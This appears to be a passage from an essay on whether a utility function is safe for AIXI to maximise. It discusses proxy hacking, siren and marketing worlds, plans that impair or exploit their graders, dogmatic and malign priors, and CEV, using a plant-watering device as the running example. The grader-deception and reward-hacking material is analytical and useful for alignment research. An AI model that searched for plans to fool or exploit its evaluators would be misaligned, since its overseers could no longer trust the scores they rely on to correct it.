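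Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe a common source of dependence in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the agent's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

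Suppose the owner has a fern, a fig and 10 litres of water. The value of an allocation is $\ln w_1 + \ln w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the litres each plant gets. This value falls without limit as either plant's share approaches zero, but the utility function includes only the fern.

| Fern | Fig | Unused | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
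| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | −2.30 |

Suppose a device is scored only on a fern's health, and the fern shares a water supply with a fig. At first the device gives the fern unused water, and the outcome improves. Once the spare water is gone, it can raise its score only by taking water from the fig. The highest-scoring plans are then the worst ones. The shared water supply is enough to cause this, without any bad luck in the utility function's errors.

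The result depends on the attributes competing with each other. If watering the fern also kept the fig moist, leaving the fig out of the objective would do little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the objective while the agent acts, but AIXI's utility function is fixed at the start.

### Unhackable proxies

One response to these results is to ask for a utility function whose value never rises while the real outcome gets worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward *hackable* if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

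"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and a linear function has one direction of steepest increase. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which makes the proxy hackable. Leaving a few terms out of the true reward, or blurring fine distinctions, therefore usually gives a hackable proxy. Finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, have gaps between their members, and nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist for them.

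This is a problem for anyone who needs an unhackable proxy, but a utility function can be safe for AIXI to maximise without being unhackable. Safety under argmax depends only on which policy the function ranks highest, while unhackability depends on how it ranks every pair of policies. The crude function for the balcony plant is hackable, because it scores pulling up the plant above watering it every other day, but it is still safe to argmax.

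An unhackable proxy with a single top-scoring policy guarantees more than safety requires. No other policy can be better by the true reward, so the top-scoring policy is the best available, not merely an acceptable one. This guarantee can fail when policies tie for the top score. A constant proxy, for example, is unhackable but lets the agent pick any policy.

The stronger demand makes sense for a system that improves gradually during training. It passes through many intermediate policies, and its developers want each increase in reward to be an improvement, or at least to do no harm. AIXI chooses the top-ranked policy directly, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is not evidence that functions safe to argmax are rare.

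### Plans that deceive the evaluator

So far the errors have come from noise or omissions. A plan can also get a high score because something in it misleads the procedure that evaluates it.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced this idea with a thought experiment about an evil AI that designs possible future worlds and shows them to people for approval. The AI would design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering where nobody will think to look. Armstrong then removes the AI from the thought experiment. If such a world is possible, an unrestricted search over all possible worlds will include it, and may select it as the one that best passes inspection, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

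One objection is that a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it, so good worlds that look good should be simpler and more common. Armstrong accepts that a search would also find many worlds that are both seductive and very nice. He worries more about *marketing worlds*, which contain no hidden evil but are optimised entirely to pass the inspection. He compares a population of free and happy people with a population of puppets whose controller can make them display any sign of happiness. Happy people don't spend all their time proving that they are happy, so the puppets will probably score higher on any scale an outside observer can apply.

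This argument depends on a trade-off between being good and looking good. If the inspection has a maximum score that a good world can reach without sacrificing anything, the puppets can only tie with it, but a tie is still unsafe. Turner makes a similar point about limiting a grader's scores to between 0 and 1. Some good plans might then score 1, but he expects that plenty of bad ones would too.

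Turner applies the idea to plans for making diamonds. The table lists three ways of scoring a plan and the kind of plan he expects a complete search to find with each.

| How the plan gets its score | What could win instead of a good plan |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities study the plan for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it will produce over the next century | A long sequence of commands that impairs the people who study it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
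| A model predicts the state of the world in 100 years, and a simple formula counts the diamond crystals | A plan that makes diamonds only for the moment of counting, exploits a mistake in the model, or makes something the formula wrongly counts as diamond |
| A learned, human-like concept of diamond responds more strongly the more diamonds the plan leads to | Objects that trigger the concept more strongly than real diamonds do |

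The first row describes deception in the ordinary sense, although it happens inside the agent's calculation, as with Turner's Einstein. In the other two rows, the plan deceives nobody but exploits the evaluator's structure in the same way.

Designers might have the evaluator give the lowest possible score to any suspicious plan. Turner answers that a reliable rule for spotting every suspicious plan would amount to a utility function that is adequate over all plans, which the designers lacked to begin with.

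His table lists conjectures. Nobody has produced the sequence of commands in the first row, and it might not exist for a careful enough group of evaluators. But designers who want to rely on its absence have to show that no possible sequence works.

### Whether independence could hold for such plans

It is reasonable to assume that error is independent of value for rounding errors, or for noise from sampling a random set of futures, but this is hard to defend for deceptive plans. The contents of a deceptive plan cause the error and also affect the plan's value. Actions devoted to the puppets can't be used to make anybody happy, so among the top-ranked plans, those with large errors tend to have low value, as with the fern and the fig.

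The tail of the error distribution is also a problem, because an evaluator that has broken down can return values far outside its usual range. Turner imagines a child who works out exactly how his mother judges his plans and finds a strange scribble that makes his model of her return 10 million, where ordinary plans get 8 or 9. The largest possible error then depends on which numbers the evaluator can output, and a normal curve fitted to ordinary plans would not predict it.

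Bounding the score removes such extreme values, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent whose rewards for profit are clipped has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Even with a bound, a deceptive plan can still score one point higher than every other plan and be chosen.

A limited search will probably miss a rare error in a utility function, but an exhaustive search will find it. Suppose one plan in a trillion deceives the evaluator into giving it 100 points, and no honest plan gets more than 90. A search of 1,000 random plans has one chance in a billion of including a deceptive one. With a trillion random plans the chance is about 63 per cent, and a search over all plans is certain to choose one. AIXI considers every plan, so it will choose a deceptive plan if one outscores every acceptable plan, however rare such plans are.

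### How robust a grader has to be

Turner concludes that nobody should build agents that search for the plan a grader rates most highly. Shah replies that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the agent can't exploit the grader's errors. He adds that the alternative, an agent with the right goal built in, has a similar risk. If training instils a slightly wrong goal, such as a liking for pictures of diamonds, the agent will search for plans that satisfy that goal instead.

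For an agent with limited abilities, Shah's standard can be much easier to meet than perfection. An error that the agent will never find does no harm, so the grader only has to avoid errors that the agent would find. Shah also expects a good grader to have more information than the finished plan. It could examine the reasoning behind the plan and the system's training history, and reject any plan that makes the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

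Turner doubts that this would be enough. He suspects that even a human-level grader is not safe against a human-level actor that knows how the grading works and wants only a high mark. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but that advantage may disappear when the inventor designs the plan to defeat the check. He also suggests that simple goals, such as moving a single strawberry, are no easier to grade than complex ones, and takes this as a sign that the trouble lies in the set-up. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a short program can grade every plan correctly if the plans are just lists of moves in noughts and crosses. The difficulty appears when the grader has to judge a plan's effects on the wider world.

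When the search is exhaustive, "cannot exploit" has a stricter meaning. AIXI considers every plan in its set, so a grader is robust enough only if it meets the one-sided condition for safety under argmax. A grader can meet this condition and still be far from perfect. If every unacceptable plan is worth less than 60 and some acceptable plan scores 90, the grader can overrate unacceptable plans by as much as 30 points and AIXI will still choose an acceptable one. But that limit has to hold for every unacceptable plan, including those nobody would think to test.

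Two of the advantages Shah describes are also missing in AIXI's case. AIXI reasons by working through every possibility and comparing the totals, so a grader reading a transcript of its reasoning would have no intention to deceive to catch. The grader also cannot improve along with the agent, because AIXI compares every plan from its first action onwards.

The grader could still refuse to judge. One of Turner's readers said that, given 5,000 years to evaluate a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 making himself and his AI assistants wiser, and if he still felt unsure, he would return an error code without looking at the plan. If a refusal counts as the lowest score, refusing can only underrate a plan, which is harmless. Turner replied that the grader still gets hacked unless the whole procedure is a perfectly robust function from plans to scores. A whitelist meets that standard, but if the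 grader has to understand an unfamiliar plan before approving it, the designers need a proof that no input can corrupt that understanding. Nobody has given such a proof for a grader that judges plans in the real world.

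## When the utility function is right and the beliefs are wrong

AIXI can choose a bad plan because its utility function overrates the plan, or because it is wrong about what the plan will do. Turner warned of the second possibility in his footnote, where he said that AIXI's prior may be malign, so it could act badly even with a good utility function. Similarly, a watering device that scores a plant's health perfectly will still let the plant die if it predicts that water would poison it.

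Experience usually corrects a belief like that, but AIXI is only guaranteed to learn what follows from the actions it takes. A device that believes water is poison never waters anything, so it may never learn that the belief is false.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and construct a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to $\pi$ because it believes that any departure leads to "hell", a world where the reward is always 0. They call this the *dogmatic prior*.

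Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, the weighted average of all the worlds AIXI considers. Let $\nu$ be a world that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 in every cycle from the first departure onwards. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every world in $\xi$ keeps some weight, so $\xi'$ is still universal.

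Values are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. By the theorem, if the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and the rest of $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$ under $\xi$, then $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal one.

The proof compares the value of following $\pi$ with the value of departing from it. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so their probabilities stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same value in both, and that value is more than $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

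Suppose the balcony device receives a reward signal that measures the plant's health correctly and that it cannot tamper with. Let $\pi$ be the policy of watering once a week, which keeps an ailing plant alive and earns an average reward of 0.3. Watering whenever the probe reads dry would earn 0.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the device gives a probability of about 0.990 to $\nu$ and 0.0099 to $\xi$. The device therefore values weekly watering at 0.3 and switching at 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009. Ten years later the probabilities are the same. The device will switch only if it comes to expect less than about 0.009 from weekly watering.

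In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI do the same, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. An AIXI that looks only one cycle ahead avoids this. Once it has learned that $\pi$ is about to be wrong, it expects almost no reward from following $\pi$ in that cycle, so it loses almost nothing by deviating.

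It takes very little to make a prior dogmatic. A universal machine that embodies the dogmatic prior can run the ordinary machine's programs with a prefix of about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine needs a longer prefix, because it has to include a description of $\pi$.

If the agent has a fixed lifetime, the result holds for every policy, computable or not. Each policy is the only optimal one for the agent's whole life under some universal prior. So whether a utility function is safe to argmax depends on the prior as well as the function. Unless every policy is acceptable, no way of assigning rewards to percepts is safe under every universal prior.

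Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime. With two possible actions, the universal machine reads one random bit per cycle and swaps the agent's action if the bit is 1. The agent doesn't know the bits in advance, so the world receives a random action whatever the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

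The same problem can also arise with other priors than the universal one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, extends the dogmatic construction to sets of worlds that do not contain their own mixture. It pairs each world with a twin that behaves the same way under $\pi$ but sends the agent to hell for any departure, and gives the twin far more weight. Leike and Hutter mention one exception, which is that an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule does end up acting as well as possible if it can always recover from a mistake in every possible world and its effective horizon grows without limit.

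AIXI's standard optimality results don't exclude dogmatic priors either. Measured with a universal machine other than its own, AIXI's Legg-Hutter intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and with a suitable choice of machine, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest. Pareto optimality doesn't exclude these priors because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival beats a policy $\pi$ in some world, it does worse in another world that repeats a history the two policies share until they choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after any other.

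### Using the fear of hell as a safeguard

If a prior can make AIXI follow a foolish policy, it can also make it follow a harmless one. The plant's owner could choose "water whenever the probe reads dry" as $\pi$, and the device would leave the plastic film alone because it would expect any departure from $\pi$ to lead to hell.

The owner must already know $\pi$ and could install it directly, as with the utility function that rewards only following one policy. The dogmatic prior is also a weaker safeguard than that utility function, because the device may abandon $\pi$ when continuing it is worth little. Suppose a heatwave nearly kills the plant and the rest of $\pi$ is now worth 0.005. If seizing a neighbour's hose would be worth 0.9 in the ordinary part of the mixture, it is worth about 0.009 overall, so the device seizes the hose. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this less likely, and for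 a fixed lifetime some $\varepsilon$ is small enough to prevent it.

The safeguard also depends on a false belief that a single observation can refute. Suppose a fault makes the device open its valve on the wrong day, and the next reward is 0.3 instead of 0. That rules out $\nu$, so the device reverts to ordinary AIXI and can again choose any plan. An observation could not remove a restraint that was part of the utility function.

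The same proof works for a ban on particular actions. Suppose hell follows only if the device touches the plant with its robot arm. The device then optimises freely among the plans that avoid this, as long as the best of them is worth more than $\varepsilon$. This is more useful than fixing the whole policy, but the owner has to list everything that should be forbidden, and an exhaustive search will find whatever the list omits.

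### Whether the agent is just being careful

Wyeth thinks people have read too much into the dogmatic prior. A concept can be simple in one programming language and complicated in another, so any choice of universal machine builds in some knowledge, and no prior represents pure ignorance. He considers it reasonable for an agent not to explore when it expects to lose too much by exploring. AIXI also keeps learning from whatever happens, so people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history instead of relying on it to explore.

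More exploration also brings more risk. BayesExp is an agent that explores enough to do well in the long run, but to do so it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet its standard of success by falling into a trap, because its actions then make no difference and its policy is as good as any other.

His remedy works against $\nu$. If somebody takes over the controls for one cycle, departs from $\pi$ and gets an ordinary reward, the agent stops expecting hell. But a different prior might favour a world that punishes only departures after the thousandth cycle. An early demonstration would not change that belief, so the teachers have to know which false belief they are correcting.

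Leike and Hutter describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt was to derive a stable distribution over universal machines from how easily they simulate each other, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but that leaves open which reference machine to use. The theorems therefore show that some universal priors are disastrous, but not whether a sensible-looking one is.

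### Civilisations inside short programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that even an ordinary choice of universal machine gives a prior that may work against whoever uses it. Suppose people in a universe that Wyeth calls Predictoria use the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and base important decisions on the predictions.

1. Some very short programs generate entire universes with rich physics. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can do this.
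2. In some of those universes, life evolves and spreads. This adds nothing to the program's length, because it follows from the physics. Call one such universe Adversaria.
3. Adversaria's inhabitants work out their own physics. They realise that programs containing them have some weight in the universal prior, and some of them want to influence the people who rely on it.
4. They work out where people use the prior for important decisions and what those people will have observed. They then write out a matching sequence in places where a simple rule might read data from their universe.
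5. A program that runs Adversaria and applies one of those reading rules therefore predicts Predictoria's camera correctly, and survives each new observation.
6. Just before an important decision, Adversaria's inhabitants change the sequence to predict whatever will lead Predictoria to act as they want.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), an exposition by Mark Xu, bases its argument on the relative complexity of universes. If a universe that simulates ours is simpler than ours, the shortest program that predicts what happens here may be one that runs that universe and finds us inside its simulation.

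Christiano argues that a program could be shorter if it goes through another universe than if it describes the data directly, because a direct program has to pick out one particular camera from everything in the universe that could supply data, which takes many bits. Adversaria's inhabitants consider only places where somebody uses the prior for something important, so they are choosing from a much shorter list. The bit counts below are invented.

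| Part of the program | Direct | Through Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 200 | 200 |
| Picking out the camera | 150 | 90 |
| The reading rule, and the chance that the inhabitants choose to write there | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 350 | 320 |

With these numbers, the program that goes through Adversaria is 30 bits shorter than the direct program, so it gets about a billion times as much weight. If its last part took 70 bits instead of 30, it would get about a thousandth as much weight as the direct program. Nobody knows the real lengths, and most of the dispute is about them.

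A malign program can change what AIXI does even with little of the weight. Suppose the utility function is correct, and one plan is worth 0.90 in the real world and another 0.89. If a malign program predicts a utility of 0 for the first and 1 for the second, AIXI chooses the second once it gives that program a probability of 1 per cent.

### Objections to the argument

One critic of Christiano's argument says that Adversaria's inhabitants have no way of knowing how to send a message. A Turing machine's rules for writing output are separate from its rules for running the universe, so the inhabitants can't learn what is being written from anything inside the universe. A machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing, has 3<sup>80</sup> possible sets of output rules. Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't have to know the right set. They can try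 to influence the output under many sets at once, by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or running unusually energetic experiments. Sets that read from one camera on one planet are also very rare, and he expects the ones the inhabitants can influence to be far more common.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that the universal prior is uncomputable. Adversaria is a computable universe, so its inhabitants can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who does, which means they can't work out how to use their influence over it. They can only simulate people who use a similar but computable predictor, and they can work out how it behaves. But any predictor that people find practical will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to predict one camera is extremely slow, so the inhabitants can't influence practical predictors.

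A commenter answered that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert can guess which advisers a government's ministers will trust without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist replied that small approximations can change the character of a self-referential problem, since each simulated predictor contains worlds with further, cruder predictors. Neither has a formal model of the situation. AIXI uses the exact prior and doesn't penalise slow programs, so in its case the objection is about whether the inhabitants could target their manipulation accurately enough.

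Wyeth also used to reject the argument, as he recounts in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025). He thought that using the universal prior was simply correct reasoning. If the prior gave serious weight to being in a simulation whose owners might interfere, people should too, and there was no attack to worry about. He had also argued that a simulation is an extra complication, that different simulators would push the predictions in different directions, and that each day without interference is evidence against the idea.

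In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, supposes that both universes have the same physics but different starting states, and that Adversaria runs a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria. A program that specifies the real planet must encode the physics, the starting state and the planet's location. A program that specifies one reconstruction must encode the same physics, Adversaria's starting state and a location there, so it may be about the same length. But any of a trillion locations in Adversaria will do, so the reconstructions together far outweigh the original. To account for the days without interference, Adversaria can abandon each reconstruction after interfering with it and start a new one that matches everything Predictoria has seen so far.

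Dai's comparison assumes that the combined weight of civilisations like Adversaria's is not much less than that of civilisations like Predictoria's. This requires that a civilisation at Predictoria's stage be fairly likely to develop such simulations later and to want to use them this way. Some civilisations won't, but Dai argues that the number of simulations each of the others can run would more than make up for it.

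### Why accurate predictions don't settle it

Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not rule out malign programs, because it limits only the total squared error of all the forecasts ever made. A malign program could predict perfectly for a century and then mislead the agent once. That single bad forecast adds at most 1 to the total, so the theorem allows it even if the only decision that mattered depended on it.

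A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a malign program could also make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to choose. If the program predicts disaster whenever AIXI departs from some policy, AIXI follows the policy and never observes anything that contradicts the program. This has the same effect as the dogmatic prior, but the false belief comes from a civilisation inside a program instead of from a badly chosen universal machine. Wyeth now regards Christiano's story as an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

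In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. If an agent concludes, by whatever reasoning, that most copies of its situation are inside simulations, then what it expects to happen next depends on what the simulators want. Changing AIXI's prior would then help only if the new prior made such simulations improbable.

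### What changed Wyeth's mind

Conversations at a conference on agent foundations persuaded Wyeth that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He was swayed by the point that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is run by something in the world it predicts. Under the universal prior, its data could as easily come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. People, however, know that anything making predictions about their universe is part of that universe. The direct program needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain, while Adversaria gets most of this information without extra bits because it only cares about decision-makers.

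The comparison therefore depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than the direct program uses to find a decision-maker. Wyeth doesn't know, but he doubts it takes many more.

He still lists several obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it. That life must appear fairly early, because a very late moment takes many bits to name. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them, and they may also need to coordinate with rival manipulators. Predictoria must be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about what Adversaria wants.

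The threat should also fade with time. A program has to specify the moment at which Adversaria interferes, and short programs can specify relatively few moments. At most about two million moments have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. If a cycle lasts one second, those moments add up to about 24 days, scattered over all of time. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation, though Wyeth expects the possibility could influence it for many years, especially around important decisions.

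He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment. Nobody has proved or disproved that malign programs get a substantial share of the weight under any natural universal machine. The theorem about the dogmatic prior requires an odd machine. Christiano's argument is about ordinary machines, but it relies on estimates of program length and guesses about what alien civilisations would do.

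### An agent outside its own world

The universal prior does not account for being run on a computer, and this affects AIXI more directly. Every program in AIXI's prior receives the agent's actions as an input from outside, and none has to describe the machine that chooses them. AIXI therefore has no reason to connect that machine's condition with its own ability to act.

Critics illustrate this with the *anvil problem*, in which a direct approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. Suppose the box that holds the balcony device's processor shades the plant, and the device can tip the box over the railing. Its utility function correctly measures the health of the actual plant. With the box in place, the plant's health averages 0.9 over the fourteen evenings, for a total of 12.6. The device predicts that with more sunlight and the same watering, the average would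 be 0.95, for a total of 13.3, so it tips the box over. The valve never opens again, health averages 0.1, and the total is 1.4.

AIXI won't necessarily make this mistake. If it has seen cameras go dark when something crushes them, it may expect darkness and no reward after the crash, and a reward-maximising version would then avoid the crash. But it struggles to represent a future in which it no longer chooses actions. The closest equivalent in the standard theory is the missing probability that researchers interpret as death, and there is no strong reason to think this corresponds to real danger.

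Wyeth suggests a small repair, in which the history records the actions that the device's motors actually performed instead of the ones AIXI chose. Whenever the two differed, because of a fault or somebody's intervention, AIXI would learn that events in the world can change its actions. It could then generalise to anvils. He adds that people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, and suggests that evolution patched the problem with things like pain. The proposal is plausible for an agent that suffers small, survivable damage first, but it offers less protection against a kind of damage that the agent meets only once.

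Christiano once raised nearly the opposite worry, that a machine running AIXI would learn physics, notice that the computer's circuits already explain its actions, and conclude that its choices make no difference. It would then base its decisions on very improbable worlds in which its choices mattered. Wyeth answers that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so adding a physical explanation of them only makes a program longer. That seems right for Hutter's AIXI, which would then avoid this problem for the same reason that it has trouble with anvils.

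### Agents whose code others can read

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objected that AIXI can't handle situations in which others read its code. Suppose a trader will sell the device cheap fertiliser only if its program contains a routine that guarantees payment. A person designing the device would add the routine. AIXI affects the world only through its outputs, so it can't take into account what others learn from its internal computations. Soares also argued that AIXI is little use for studying agents that rewrite themselves.

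Wyeth accepts that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement. He replies to the trader example that nobody could read AIXI's code, because no program computes AIXI. Soares mostly avoids this difficulty by discussing AIXItl, which does have a program. Wyeth's main reply is that people would do no better. If a doctor would treat a patient only if a brain scan showed a particular pattern, the patient could try to think certain kinds of thought and hope they produced it. Wyeth proposes giving AIXI similar abilities by letting it choose some of what it computes and receive the results as percepts. He also thinks such situations hardly ever occur. They are rare for people, but software is much easier to copy and inspect than a brain.

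### Predicting one's own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to state the common complaints about AIXI precisely and to prove that the failures occur. It concentrates on a variant that puts actions and percepts into a single sequence and predicts the whole sequence with the universal prior. This looks like an obvious way to put the agent inside its world, since the prior's programs now have to account for what the agent does.

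A small example shows the danger of the obvious method. Suppose the device is deciding whether to open its valve, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has rained unseen. The programs in which it has rained assign a 50 per cent chance to the device leaving the valve shut, and the programs in which it hasn't assign a 1 per cent chance. Opening the valve gives a plant health of 0.8 whether or not it has rained. Leaving it shut gives 1 if it has rained and 0 if it hasn't.

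An ordinary AIXI values leaving the valve shut at 0.1 and opens it. The variant conditions its beliefs about the world on leaving the valve shut, and by Bayes' rule this raises the chance of rain to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. Leaving the valve shut then looks better than opening it. The variant has treated its own choice as evidence of rain, although the choice doesn't affect the weather. Planning further ahead makes this worse, because conditioning on a later action can change the probability of an earlier percept.

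Meulemans and colleagues (November 2025) also build agents that predict their own actions, but apply this to situations with several agents. Such an agent can reason that another agent may be running a similar algorithm. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the other player being a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects it to cooperate half the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, and defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always expects to do better by defecting.

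These agents have to predict other agents that are predicting them, which could create an endless regress. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealised agents of this kind can still reach consistent predictions of each other. This is an advance on AIXI, which can't include an agent as powerful as itself among its hypotheses. But their universal agents start from a Solomonoff prior, so the malign-prior argument may apply to them too. A better account of how an agent fits into its world also doesn't make a bad utility function safe.

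### Which utility functions these faults threaten

The policy-matching function $U_p$ gives 1 for following a chosen policy $p$ and 0 for any departure. It avoids most of these problems because its score depends only on actions, so no prediction about percepts can make following $p$ look worse.

| Fault | Functions that depend on percepts or on the world | The policy-matching function $U_p$ |
|---|---|---|
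| Indifference prior | Every policy ties, if the function reads percepts alone | Unaffected |
| Dogmatic prior | The agent may follow a policy that has nothing to do with its goal | Unaffected |
| Malign programs | False predictions may decide an important choice | Unaffected |
| The agent ignores its dependence on its hardware | It may destroy the hardware in pursuit of its goal | It does so only if $p$ prescribes it |
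| Other people can read or alter the machine | No protection | No protection |

The first three entries in the last column assume that the agent maximises exactly. Suppose instead that it settles for any policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best, and that it has the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for some policy $\pi$ that differs from $p$ in the first cycle. After that cycle, it expects to be in hell with probability about 0.990. A policy that follows $p$ in hell and acts arbitrarily everywhere else is then good enough. The real world isn't hell, so in practice the agent could do anything.

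An agent maximising $U_p$ will also follow $p$ when it is unsure of its own future behaviour. Departing from $p$ now guarantees a score of 0, while following it leaves some chance of 1, even if the agent suspects that a fault will make it depart later.

No utility function can protect against the machine breaking or somebody rewiring it. $U_p$ also doesn't help if people react to the agent's code as well as its actions, because a policy that is harmless in one machine may then have bad results in another. Although AIXI's beliefs hardly matter under $U_p$, the designers' beliefs matter a great deal, because the designers have to know what $p$ will do in the real world before they can call it acceptable.

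## Attempts to write down a goal that is safe to maximise

The policy-matching function $U_p$ is safe only because its designers already know a good policy. A more useful goal would rank an acceptable plan first even if nobody had thought of it. Most serious candidates attempt this with the indirect approach described in the EA Forum's entry *Indirect normativity*. The designers describe a process that would work out what is good, such as a person's reflection under ideal conditions, and the agent maximises whatever that process favours.

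### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed the best-known target of this kind, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree and hold back where they conflict.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the extrapolation for a single decision-maker. It starts from how someone decides now and works out how they would decide if they knew more, had time for more arguments or had more self-control. Suppose the plant's owner tells the device to water every day. If he knew that daily watering rots the roots, he would want the device to ignore the instruction. Now suppose a flatmate wants the plant gone because she thinks it is poisonous to her cat.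 If the plant is harmless, the disagreement disappears once both know the facts. If she simply hates plants, the disagreement may remain, and under CEV the device should do nothing about it.

A correct formula for CEV would come close to stating intended value itself, so an exhaustive search would have little error to exploit, but nobody has such a formula. Arbital's description says the arguments must not be "hacking my brain", so a formal version would have to separate arguments that inform a person from arguments that only change his mind. A search over all possible arguments will find many that only change his mind.

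Idealising a person may also not give a single answer. *On the limits of idealized values* raises problems of circularity and indeterminacy, and doubts that the procedure yields a privileged standard of value. For example, a person who studies ethics before economics may end up with different values from one who does the reverse, and asking which order an ideal person would choose raises the same question again. Some of this indeterminacy is compatible with safety under argmax, because two different results do no harm if both lead to acceptable plans. But somebody would have to show that every result the procedure might give leads to acceptable plans.

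CEV is still a target rather than a design. Yudkowsky has said that it is meant for a very advanced AI whose makers can already aim it reliably at complicated goals, and so not for a first attempt. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats CEV as a possible best solution but thinks it may be very hard to implement, so he looks for less ideal goals that might be easier.

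### True Names

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect that a formula might exist. Goodhart's law is not inevitable, he argued, because some formal definitions capture an informal idea so well that people can optimise for them as hard as they like and still get what they meant. He calls such a definition the *True Name* of the idea. One of his examples is *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

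$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Suppose the balcony device posts a number on a public page each day, and the owner doesn't want burglars to learn from it whether he is at home. He might ask for the number to be uncorrelated with his presence. The device could then post 0 when he is away, and −1 or 1 with equal probability when he is at home. The average is 0 in both cases, so the correlation is zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell from the number whether he is at home. If he is away a third of the time, the mutual information between the number and his presence is 0.92 bits, which is the full entropy of his presence.

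Requiring zero mutual information between the number and his presence rules this out, because it makes the two statistically independent. No way of reading the number can then improve a burglar's guess. The proof covers every posting scheme and every burglar, including schemes that nobody has thought of, as an exhaustive search requires.

The guarantee covers only the variables in the formula. If the device posts its number later on days when the owner is away, the posting time reveals his absence even though the number doesn't. An optimiser with a reason to leak the information would look for omissions like this.

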